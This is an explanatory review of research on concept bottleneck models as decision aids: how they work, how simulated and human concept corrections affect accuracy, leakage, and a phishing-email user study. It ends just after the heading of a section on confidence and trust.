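# Do Concept Bottleneck Models Help People Decide More Accurately? Evidence from User Studies

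## How a concept bottleneck model gives advice, and what counts as an accuracy gain

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches its answer in two stages. It first estimates whether certain concepts, which are features people have names for, are present in the input, such as a striped chest in a photograph of a bird. It then computes the answer, here the species, only from those concepts. The narrow layer that holds the concepts is the bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived an older idea under this name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They applied it to grading arthritis from knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and to telling apart 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

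An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to an answer with no intermediate step that a person could inspect. A CBM has such a step, and users can also change its values. Advocates therefore expect people to decide more accurately with a CBM than they would alone or with an AI that gives only an answer. Only experiments on people can settle whether this is true, and few have been done.

### The two stages

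A concept encoder g turns the input x into a list of concept values c, and a label predictor f turns c into the answer y, so y = f(g(x)). The encoder is usually a large network, because detecting concepts such as stripes from pixels is hard, but the predictor can be tiny. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses a logistic regression, which multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability.

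A small example shows the mechanics. It borrows two species from one of their experiments, the Savannah sparrow and Le Conte's sparrow, but the weights are invented. Code a concept as +1 if the encoder detects it and −1 if not. Give "striped chest" a weight of 1.5, "white throat" 0.5 and "warm-coloured eyebrow" −0.8, where positive weights count towards the Savannah sparrow. Then

score = 1.5 × stripes + 0.5 × throat − 0.8 × eyebrow

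probability of Savannah sparrow = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If the encoder fails to detect the stripes on a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, a white throat and no warm eyebrow, the score is −1.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 = −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.45. This is below one half, so the model answers "Le Conte's sparrow". A user who sees the stripes can click on that concept to change its value from −1 to +1. The score then becomes 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.8, the probability rises to 0.94, and the answer changes to "Savannah sparrow".

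In an intervention, the user overrides one or more values in c, and f computes the answer again from the altered list. The encoder does not run again and the weights do not change, so the correction affects only the answer for this bird. An intervention also does not assume anything about causes in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee might not cause arthritis, but if the two go together, correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade.

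Some true corrections don't change the model's answer. In the example, the stripes carry more weight than the other two concepts together (1.5 against 1.3), so they alone decide which species the model names. If the encoder had also missed the white throat, the score would have been −1.2. Correcting only the throat would have raised the score to −0.2, and the model would still have named the same wrong species.

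Real encoders produce graded values. In the models that Bogani and colleagues built, each concept value lies between −1 and +1, but the screen shows only "detected" or "not detected". If the value for stripes in the example is −0.1, the score is 1.15 and the probability of a Savannah sparrow is 0.76, even though the box for stripes is still grey. The researchers had to warn participants that the same set of boxes could come with different answers. An intervention in their interface always sets the concept to the opposite extreme, so a value of −0.5 becomes +1, and a second click restores the original value.

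To train a CBM, developers need examples that carry both the right answer and the right concept values. Koh and colleagues compare three procedures:

- Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts, and separately fits f to the same annotations. The predictor learns from true concept values only.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to whatever g puts out, errors included. The predictor can learn to discount a concept that the encoder often gets wrong.
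- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. With a small λ, the encoder can bend a concept towards whatever helps the answer.

The choice of training method matters for users because a person who intervenes supplies a true concept value, and an independently trained predictor has learned from true values. After joint training with a small λ, the number labelled "striped chest" may not track striped chests closely, in which case correcting it may do little good. The predictor must also get information from the image only through the concepts, because the user's correction would not affect any part of the answer based on other information from the image.

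### The argument for a gain

The case for CBMs as decision aids is strongest where people can judge the concepts more easily than the answer. Someone who can't name either sparrow can still see stripes. In a simulation by Koh and colleagues, a computer replaced predicted concepts with their true values, and the model's accuracy rose. They thought a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, but added that showing this "would require more careful human studies". *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) also addressed the fact that no human had made any of the corrections. Concluding from the simulation that CBMs improve human decisions requires five assumptions.

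1. People can check the concepts. They must judge "striped chest" or "time pressure" more reliably than the encoder does, at least in the cases where the encoder fails.
2. They notice the errors. A user who reads the answer and skips the concepts will find nothing.
3. They correct what they notice. This takes effort, and the user may doubt that it is worth a click.
4. The answer improves. The predictor must give the right answer once the concepts are right, and the user must have corrected a concept that carries enough weight.
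5. They then rely on the answer rightly, accepting it when it is correct and rejecting it when it is still wrong.

The simulation assumed that people check, notice and correct without error, and tested only whether the answer then improves. Even if each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about one time in three. People can also introduce errors when correcting, by changing a concept that the encoder had right.

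Users can also overrule a model without editing its concepts. For example, a user who sees that the model has missed an obvious stripe can conclude that its answer rests on a mistake and reject it. This requires only fixed concepts, which the user can read but not change. If people mostly use concepts this way, editable concepts will help little more than fixed ones. Only an experiment that tests both types can show whether editable concepts help more.

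### Better than what?

Researchers use three baselines, and the same team can beat one and lose to another.

The most obvious baseline is a study arm (a group of participants who all get the same kind of support) that works without AI. Comparing this arm with people who have a CBM shows whether the tool is better than no tool. It is weak evidence that the concepts help, because the AI's answer alone may account for the whole gain. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave hard visual puzzles to 100 students in five arms. Unaided students got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between seeing the answer alone and seeing it with a written explanation, a heat map or a set of probabilities. If the study had compared only the unaided and explanation arms,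 the explanation would have seemed to cause the gain.

To show that the concepts themselves improve accuracy, a study has to compare people who see the model's answer and its concepts with people who see only the answer (label-only advice). Both arms should use the same model and the same items. To tell whether a gain comes from seeing concepts or from changing them, the study also needs separate arms for fixed and editable concepts. Bogani and colleagues ran four arms: no support, label only, fixed concepts and editable concepts.

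The remaining baseline is the AI alone, which requires only the model's score on the same items and no extra participants. It shows whether the person adds anything. A team that scores below its own AI would have been more accurate if the person had accepted every answer. Complementarity is a demanding standard that requires the team to beat both the AI alone and unaided people, though Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the word for beating the AI alone. In either sense, the result depends on the AI's accuracy, because an AI that is right 60% of the time is much easier to beat than one that is right 80% of the time. Researchers often set this accuracy by choosing the items. Cohen and colleagues picked ten puzzles, of which the AI had solved six. Bogani and colleagues showed each participant eight items that the model classified correctly and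 two that it did not.

In a between-subjects design, each person is assigned to one condition, and researchers compare the groups. Chance differences in skill between the groups add noise to the comparison, so these studies need many participants. In a within-subjects design, each person works under every condition and serves as their own control. This takes fewer people, but the effects of practice and fatigue can be mistaken for effects of the support. Bogani and colleagues combined the two designs: the kind of support varied between subjects, and each subject saw both right and wrong answers from the model.

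### The arithmetic of team accuracy

Divide the items into those where the AI's advice is right and those where it is wrong. Let q be the AI's accuracy, so that a share q of the items falls in the "right" group and 1 − q in the "wrong" group. Let h1 be the share of correct final decisions that people make when the advice is right, and h0 the share when it is wrong. The right-advice items contribute q × h1 correct decisions per item overall, the wrong-advice items contribute (1 − q) × h0, and the sum is

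team accuracy = q·h1 + (1 − q)·h0

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same identity as correct acceptances plus correct overrides.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and people decide correctly on 90% of the items where it is right (h1 = 0.9) and 40% of those where it is wrong (h0 = 0.4). The team's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. This is no better than always agreeing with the AI, because people catch 40% of its errors but reject 10% of its correct answers. The team would reach 84% if a concept display raised h0 to 0.6, or if it raised h1 to 0.95. A five-point gain in h1 raises team accuracy as much as a 20-point gain in h0 because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong.

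By this formula, the team is more accurate than the AI alone only if h0 / (1 − h1) is greater than q / (1 − q). If the AI is 80% accurate, people must correct its wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they change its right answers to wrong ones. If it is 90% accurate, they must do so at more than nine times the rate.

In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, eighty students, twenty in each arm, answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six of ten. Students who saw the AI's answer and explanation scored 89.2% when the AI was right and 47.5% when it was wrong. The formula gives 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%, which matches the reported accuracy. Students who saw only the answer scored 62.5% and 27.5%, or 48.5% overall. Of the 24-point difference, 8 points came from questions where the AI was wrong.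 The other 16, or two thirds of the gain, came from students accepting correct advice they would otherwise have rejected, although people usually recommend explanations as a way to catch errors.

The Bogani experiments provide much less data on h0 than on h1, because each participant saw only two items with a wrong answer. With 85 people in an arm, the target minimum, h1 rests on 680 decisions and h0 on 170. A share near one half estimated from 170 decisions has a standard error of about four percentage points, so two arms can easily differ by five points in h0 by chance.

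### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. In a task with two possible answers, such as the choice between two sparrows, the overreliance rate is 1 − h0 and the underreliance rate is 1 − h1. With more options, the overreliance rate can be lower than 1 − h0, because a person can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one. Cohen and colleagues therefore count a recovery only when the participant reaches the correct solution.

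Neither rate by itself shows whether the advice changed anyone's answer. A person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have copied it or made the same mistake independently. To distinguish these cases, many researchers have participants answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found this procedure in 20. Researchers can then define overreliance more strictly, as dropping a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Even then, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice.

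Schoeffer and colleagues note that this procedure may lead people to anchor on their first answer, and that in much real work people don't make a separate decision before seeing the AI's advice. A study that shows the advice from the start can get some of the same information by including a group that decides without advice. If people without advice get 70% right on the items where the AI is wrong, and people with advice get 55%, the advice lowered accuracy on those items by 15 percentage points, although we can't tell which individuals it misled.

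### Why trust, confidence and agreement are not accuracy

How often a person agrees with the AI is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how accurately they decide. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten decisions in which the AI is right on seven. A person who agrees with the AI seven times scores 100% if those are the seven right answers, but only 40% if they include all three wrong ones. Someone who accepted 70% of the advice at random would score 58% on average, below the AI's own 70%.

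An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a within-subjects experiment with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues recorded each student's answer and confidence before any help, after the AI's answer, and after an explanation. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and accuracy was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's answer, and the explanation raised it to 3.81. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest accuracy gain from the explanation.

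Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, and researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. People may still follow a system they distrust when they are short of time, or overrule one they trust when they are confident in their own judgement. Some studies infer trust from behaviour instead. Furby and colleagues treated a high rate of agreement between participants' labels and the model's as a sign of trust, although agreement is ambiguous. A user who keeps finding wrong concepts in a CBM's output has reason to trust the model less, and may make better decisions as a result.

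## Simulated corrections: what happens when a computer fixes the concepts

Most of the evidence that corrections improve a CBM's answers comes from simulations that use values stored in a dataset in place of a user's corrections. Researchers call the simulated user an oracle. Koh and colleagues established this method in 2020, and papers from 2026 still use it.

### The 2020 experiments

In the knee task, the model predicts an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues measured its root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical distance in grades between the model's answer and the radiologists'. Before any correction, the three kinds of CBM had errors between 0.418 and 0.435, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. The researchers tried correcting each of the ten concepts alone on a separate set of x-rays and ranked them by how much each correction helped. The oracle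 then corrected the concepts in that order for every test image. Two corrections per image reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The gain depended on how the model was built. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others before correction but the best once the oracle had replaced all ten concepts, as expected of a predictor trained on true values. A jointly trained model that put very little weight on concept accuracy (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when given the true concepts. Corrections also helped less when a single linear layer replaced the three-layer label predictor, even though accuracy before correction was similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. This last result matters for decision support because Bogani and colleagues use a linear predictor of this kind.

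On the bird task, the CBMs misclassified 20% to 24% of photographs before any corrections, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Here the oracle corrected related concepts together, so one query about wing colour corrected every wing-colour concept. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several queries. The queries were made in random order, and many were probably irrelevant to the bird in the picture.

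The "true" values in both tasks gave the oracle more help than a user could. Crowdworkers who were not birding experts had labelled the bird photographs, and some called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every bird of a species the majority label for that species. The oracle's corrections thus describe a typical member of the correct species, and a full set of them nearly identifies it. Koh and colleagues kept the oracle from filling in body parts hidden from view, but still called the results "optimistic". In the knee data, radiologists had graded most of the concepts only for patients with arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. All other patients received zeros for those concepts, so a zero from the oracle is partly a sign that the grade is low.

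### Recent versions

Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, ran the same kind of test on cancer images. They gave their models concept labels for only 10% of the training patients. The oracle corrected every concept that the model had wrongly classified as detected or not detected. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen malignant case higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

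In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of concepts with text. One model writes several captions for an image, with class names blanked out, and a second model predicts the class from the captions alone. For the 20 classes the system most often got wrong in each dataset, the researchers added a phrase to the caption and ran the second model again.

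| Source | Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Knee arthritis, two concepts corrected | Error in grades (lower is better) | above 0.4 | about 0.3 |
| Ma and Gilhuijs | Breast masses | AUC | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Ma and Gilhuijs | Breast calcifications | AUC | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Ma and Gilhuijs | Lung nodules | AUC | 0.764 | 0.903 |
| Cagliyan and colleagues | Flowers, 20 hardest classes | Accuracy | 60.6% | 72.8% |
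| Cagliyan and colleagues | Everyday objects (CIFAR-100), 20 hardest classes | Accuracy | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Cagliyan and colleagues | Birds, 20 hardest classes | Accuracy | 41.7% | 55.5% |

The gains in the cancer results range from 0.011 for breast masses to 0.139 for lung nodules. Even a user who fixed every concept error for breast masses would barely improve the model's ranking of cases. The nodule model had the least accurate concepts of the three, so it had the most to correct. Some of its gain may also reflect raters agreeing with themselves, because both the nodule concepts and the malignancy label came from radiologists' ratings.

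Cagliyan and colleagues attribute their gains of 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points to "human intervention", but no people took part. The added phrase was the top-ranked one for the image's true class, so only someone who already knew that class could have picked it. A user who misidentified the bird would add a misleading phrase just as easily.

Some papers go further and claim that this kind of evidence shows a successful human-AI team. Balloli, Beery and Bondi-Kelly (2024), in *Are They the Same Picture?*, adapted a CBM to search a photo collection for birds of the same species. They report "human-AI complementarity" because retrieval became nearly perfect as the share of corrected concepts grew. The corrections came from the dataset and covered both the search photo and the photos in the collection. The experiment did not measure how well people do alone, so it cannot show that a team would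 do better than people alone.

### What a real corrector would have to do

A model's accuracy under simulated correction predicts how accurately people will decide with it only if they know which concepts are wrong, correct each one without error, and then accept the model's answer.

Knowing which concepts are wrong is hard, and Ma and Gilhuijs list it as a limitation of their test. Koh and colleagues' oracle avoided the problem by supplying the next value whether or not the model had erred. A person working that way would have to check wings, bill, belly and the rest for every photograph. In practice users will look for a sign of error, and the most obvious one is a surprising answer, but often the answer won't be surprising even when a concept is wrong. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, studied systems that reach a medical diagnosis from a few concepts, picked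 one at a time. With the strongest earlier method, 27.1% of the correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrong concept, averaged over five sets of medical images. Their own method reduced this to 9.6%. A clinician who fixed such errors would spend effort on diagnoses that were already right.

People also make mistakes about concepts, and may make more of them than the model does. Koh and colleagues' bird models already predicted about 97% of concept values correctly, though many of these were absent features that were easy to rule out. A user who replaced every value and was right 95% of the time would make the values less accurate. Simulations of limited expertise tend to leave out such mistakes. In Balloli and colleagues' simulation, the less expert user knows fewer concepts but is never wrong about the ones they know.

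A person with many cases to review may also notice a wrong concept and leave it uncorrected, particularly if the model's answer looks right. Experiments are needed to measure how often people use the controls in practice, and the gain in the sparrow experiment was among people who did use them.

Finally, oracle studies score the model's answer after correction, which assumes that the user always accepts it. In the formula for team accuracy, this sets h1 to 1 and h0 to 0. Suppose corrections raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%. If users accept 90% of its right answers and fix 40% of its wrong ones, the team's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, so half of the simulated gain is lost.

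### Leakage: when a true correction makes the answer worse

Even a user who did all of this could end up with a worse answer, because the model's number for a concept may contain information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms, in which the number for one concept contains too much information about either another concept or the final answer. Leakage about the answer means that I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is the model's number for the concept, C is the true label, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

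The sparrow model from the previous section shows how this can do damage. Suppose a Le Conte's sparrow has a striped chest, no white throat and a warm eyebrow. With the true values, the score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the model would wrongly favor the Savannah sparrow, with a probability of 0.55. During joint training, however, the encoder can learn to lower its "stripes" value whenever the bird looks like a Le Conte's, because this improves the answers. If it outputs −0.2 for stripes, the score is −0.3 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −1.6, the probability of a Savannah sparrow falls to 0.17, and the model is right. The user sees "not detected" next to a plainly striped chest and clicks to correct it. The value jumps to +1, which removes the information that the bird looks like a Le Conte's, and the model switches to the wrong species.

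Espinosa Zarlenga argues that practical models need some leakage, though most researchers have treated it as a defect to remove. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, and a model confined to a list without "scales", for example, will not identify reptiles well. In one of the paper's examples, an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, used only 22 concepts and named 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%, and it detected the concepts about equally well.

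The predictor might rely on the 500 unlabelled values and fail to respond to the user's corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that with an incomplete concept list, some leaky designs almost entirely stopped responding to corrections. The proposed remedy is an extra training penalty for wrong answers given after every concept has been set to its true value. With this penalty, the 500-value model responded well, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict model was with all 22 concepts corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this kind of leakage benign. It requires that the unlabelled values hold whatever the concepts miss (sufficiency) and that information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes (localisation).

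This is a strong argument if the goal is team accuracy, since advice that is right 73% of the time is a much better starting point than advice that is right 48% of the time. But when much of the answer comes from unlabelled values, a wrong concept is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. Users who read the concepts without editing them, and reject the advice when they see a wrong one, will therefore reject more correct answers.

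In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied with *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which proved that sufficiency and localisation do not make corrections safe. They constructed cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, yet true corrections increase the error by an arbitrarily large amount. This happens because a correction changes the concept but leaves the unlabelled values as they were. The predictor has learned which combinations of the two go together, including mistaken ones, and the correction can produce a combination that did not occur in training. The same can happen with a complete list of concepts if the user corrects one concept but not another that normally goes with it.

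The proposed penalty also covers only the case where the user corrects every concept, which users will rarely do with a long list. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss, a measure of error that accounts for the model's confidence. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that raises the loss, reduced this to 51.4%. The rises were small, averaging 0.0054 at their highest point with the original penalty and 0.0004 with both, so they may have changed few answers. They still weaken the assumption that every true correction helps, or at least does no harm.

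### Simulations with fallible people

Three groups tried to replace the perfect oracle with something more like a person. In all three projects, the human input was independent of the model's output, so the results could not have shown whether people follow bad advice from the model.

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing real users. The researchers first simulated uncertainty using mixed images of handwritten digits and a set of chest x-rays, and found that models trained on definite concept labels performed poorly when the corrector was unsure. They then recruited 89 people online. Each person described two bird photographs on all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and dragged bars to show how likely each option was. About half of the photographs were ones that the models tended to get wrong.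 The participants never saw a model. The researchers later fed the resulting 4,984 descriptions to the models as if they were corrections.

Some of these human corrections fixed a wrong answer, but others introduced an error, even when a near-ideal procedure chose which concept to correct next. The participants tended to overestimate high probabilities and underestimate low ones, often by rounding to 100% or leaving out an unlikely option. Sometimes the photograph hid the body part in question, so nobody could have known the value. Training the models on uncertain labels helped but did not fully solve the problem. Since the participants were crowdworkers describing unfamiliar birds, experts might do better, though not on parts that the photograph hides.

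If people are sometimes worse than the model, the model could learn when to ask them. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) presents a CBM that can hand any concept, or the final answer, to a person. An adjustable penalty controls how readily it does so. Most of the people were simulated. On artificial data, the "experts" were programs that gave the right label 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. On a set of 10,000 small photographs, the final answers came from real people who had labelled the images for an earlier project, while an oracle supplied the concepts. The listed concepts were not enough to distinguish a deer from a cat, so asking for the final answer helped. With no penalty for asking, accuracy reached 98.4%, and the model still decided 82% of the images on its own. Accuracy was 91.9% when the model could hand over only the final answer and 90.7%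 when it could hand over only concepts.

The bird data gave a less encouraging result. The researchers drew each concept label at random, based on how unsure the original annotators had been, and assumed an expert who always identified the species correctly. Once asking carried a real penalty, a model that could ask about concepts did no better than one that could not. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that there is no advantage in asking people about concepts they may get wrong. Asking could still help in individual cases. For one sparrow half hidden by grass, the model asked about five of the 112 concepts, and the imperfect replies corrected its species prediction.

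In *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025), the system can answer alone, hand the case to a person, or combine its own answer with the person's. It chooses among these options based on the concepts. All of the people were simulated by taking correct labels and adding errors at rates from 10% to 50%. The system generally beat earlier methods that choose only between human and machine, most clearly when the simulated experts were unreliable. On a set of celebrity faces, it got 91% of the concepts right but only 35% of the answers. The low answer accuracy is less surprising given that six yes-or-no concepts allow only 64 combinations and there were 256 classes to tell apart. The simulated expert supplies a final answer without using the concepts, while the software uses them to work out its own answer and to decide whether to involve the expert.

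## The email experiment: little gain over plain advice in a familiar task

Unlike the simulations, the experiments by Bogani and colleagues showed people a CBM's output and recorded what they decided. The researchers chose two contrasting tasks, one using emails and the other using photographs of sparrows. Most people have had to judge a suspicious email, but whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. The sparrow task is unfamiliar, but its concepts are easy to see. In the email experiment, people did better with the AI's answer than without it, and adding the concepts brought no clear further gain.

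### The design that both experiments share

The researchers recruited 952 native English speakers from the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or left the browser tab more than three times. That left 705 people, 363 in the email experiment and 342 in the sparrow experiment.

The email experiment randomly assigned participants to no support, label-only advice, fixed concepts or editable concepts. Everyone practiced on two emails and then classified ten more, five from each class, rating their confidence each time. The three groups with support saw the model's answer from the start.

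Participants received no feedback during the task on whether their answers were right. People often get none in real use, and feedback would have let participants improve as they went along. The five most accurate people in each group won a £5 bonus. The supported groups read in the instructions that the AI could make mistakes and that trusting it blindly could lower their accuracy, but not that it was right on eight of the ten items.

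Before starting, the concept groups, unlike the label-only group, read a definition of each of the six concepts and learned which answer it pointed to, for instance that time pressure suggests fraud. Reading this list could help people know what to look for, even if they then ignored the concepts the model detected. A fifth group given the list and the AI's answer, but not the detected concepts, would have separated the effect of reading the list from the effect of seeing those concepts. Without such a group, any advantage of concepts over labels in either experiment may come partly from reading the list.

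Ten answers from one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because a careful reader will do well on most emails and a careless one badly. Some emails are also harder than others. The researchers therefore used mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives each person and each item its own adjustment:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + effect of the support + person's skill + item's easiness

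Here p is the chance of a correct answer. The method treats the skill and easiness terms as random draws from bell-shaped distributions (the "random effects"). It estimates the effect of each kind of support (the "fixed effects") while accounting for these terms.

Four groups make six pairs to compare. Each comparison yields a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the support had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below .05, but the more comparisons they make, the likelier it is that one falls below .05 by luck. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons to account for this. In the email experiment, the comparison of label-only advice with no support had a raw p-value of .007, which became .043 after multiplying by six. With the correction, researchers get fewer false alarms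 but miss some real differences. The p-values below include it wherever the researchers made several comparisons.

### The emails

The emails came from a dataset of phishing, spam and legitimate messages, which Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky describe in *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025). Bogani and colleagues used phishing and legitimate emails of under 400 words that people had written in English. From a test set of 1,000, they picked 24 emails that the model classified correctly and six that it got wrong. They later found that they had shown the wrong concept values for one email, so they discarded the 91 answers to it. This did not change the results.

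Three of the concepts pointed to fraud ("problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction") and three to a legitimate email ("update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request"). Participants saw the subject line and the text, with placeholders for the names of people and companies. The researchers removed the sender's address because a strange address often reveals phishing, and none of the six concepts covers it. With the address visible, people could have classified many emails without looking at the concepts.

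### Accuracy

Unaided people classified 76% of the emails correctly. Accuracy was 81% with label-only advice and 83% with either fixed or editable concepts. All three aided groups did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another.

The remaining two-point difference could still be real. Each group gave around 900 answers, and by a rough calculation, concepts could be anywhere from about two points worse to six points better than labels. The experiment is good evidence against a large gain from concepts, but not against a modest one.

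When the advice was right, all three kinds of support improved accuracy over no support (p < .001 each), and by about the same amount. When it was wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people with only the label (p = .047). This was the only clear advantage of concepts over labels in the email experiment. Unaided people did about as well as the fixed-concepts group on the emails with wrong advice, so the concepts seem to have kept the wrong label from misleading people rather than helped them see something they would otherwise have missed. It is uncertain whether the label misled people at all, since those with only the label did not do significantly worse than unaided people (p = .218).

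There are reasons to be careful with the 13-point difference. The researchers multiplied the raw p-value, about .004, by 12 because they made 12 comparisons of this kind. Had they also counted the six overall comparisons, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The result also comes from only six emails, of which each person saw two. The regression allowed for some emails being harder than others, but not for concepts helping more on some emails than on others, so it probably understates how much the difference would vary with new emails.

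The editable-concepts group also saw the detected concepts, but on the same emails it had no significant advantage over the label-only group (p = 1). Its estimated advantage was a little over half that of the fixed-concepts group, and the difference between the two concept groups could easily have arisen by chance. Concepts may well help people resist wrong advice, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

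### What people did with the controls

People who could edit the concepts made an average of 6.87 changes to the 60 concept values they saw across ten emails. They changed only 22% of the concepts that the model had got wrong, and 9% of those it had got right. Thirty-one of the 87 people (36%) never changed anything, even though the instructions asked them to adjust concepts they disagreed with.

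The changes brought no visible gain in accuracy. People classified 82% of emails correctly when they made at least one change and 83% when they made none (p = .248). This similar accuracy could hide a benefit, because people may click more when they find an email difficult. Leaving out the 31 people who never used the controls did not alter the comparison between groups.

Most of the detected concepts were right, so even a 9% rate adds up to many changes. Combining the two rates with the average of 6.87 suggests that more than half of all changes were to concepts the model had detected correctly, at least according to the dataset. Some of these changes were probably experiments, since the instructions also invited people to click on a concept to see whether the answer would change.

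Better corrections would not have helped much either. When Bogani and colleagues gave their label predictor the dataset's own concept labels, it classified 93% of the test emails correctly, compared with 92.3% when it used the detected concepts. The perfect corrector assumed in the simulations would therefore have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. There may have been more room for improvement on the six misclassified emails in the experiment. But across the test set, the main problem was that the six concepts cannot separate every phishing email from every legitimate one, even when all of them are correct.

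### Concepts without a clear right answer

Correcting a concept also assumes that it has a right value, which is doubtful for emails. Two of the researchers independently marked the six concepts in the experiment's emails, using the definitions that participants had read. They agreed 74% of the time, compared with 90% for the sparrow photographs. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. If people who designed the task disagree on about a quarter of the email concepts, participants are unlikely to correct them reliably.

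The dataset's own labels have similar problems. Tóth and colleagues assigned them with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 100 emails that two experts also labelled, the model chose exactly the same set of emotions as the experts only 25% of the time. Jaccard similarity, the number of labels both sides chose divided by the number either side chose, averaged 0.60 for emotions such as fear and urgency, on which four of the six concepts are based. It averaged only 0.23 for the sender's aims, on which the other two, "attachment interaction" and "reply request", are based. The experts found some of the model's extra labels reasonable, so part of the disagreement arose because an email can reasonably be labelled in more than one way. Still, these labels determined which concepts counted as wrongly detected in the figures of 22% and 9%.

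Renaming the concepts added to the problem. Bogani and colleagues wanted labels that participants would understand, so they changed "curiosity" to "update notification" and defined it as information about activities or interests within an existing service or relationship. They also changed "neutral" to "operational tone". But the detector was trained to find what Claude had labelled as curiosity, so a participant who applied the new definition perfectly could change a value that the dataset counts as correct.

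Even by the dataset's labels, the model detected some concepts badly. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged emails that really have the concept, with recall (R), the share of emails with the concept that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. The score is low if either part is low, so a detector cannot do well by flagging only the few cases it is surest of. Bogani and colleagues report these results for the 1,000 test emails:

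| Concept shown to participants | Label in the dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Urgency | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Problem alert | Fear or authority | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Operational tone | Neutral | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Update notification | Curiosity | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Reply request | Reply | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Attachment interaction | Open attachment | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

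The attachment figures mean that the detector flagged seven emails, five of them correctly, and missed 62 of the 67 that had the concept. One likely reason is that only 50 of the 1,064 training emails had it. Users could learn almost nothing from seeing "attachment interaction" shown as not detected.

In simulations on two image datasets, *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that corrections helped less as the researchers added more noise to the concept labels. This held for all six methods of choosing which concept to correct. Accuracy also fell as noise increased when the simulated user corrected every concept.

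Bogani and colleagues conclude that the concepts in a CBM should be as objective as possible. The email experiment is consistent with this advice but cannot establish it. Perfect concepts would have added so little to the model's accuracy that corrections would have achieved little even if everyone had agreed on every concept.

### Confidence and trust

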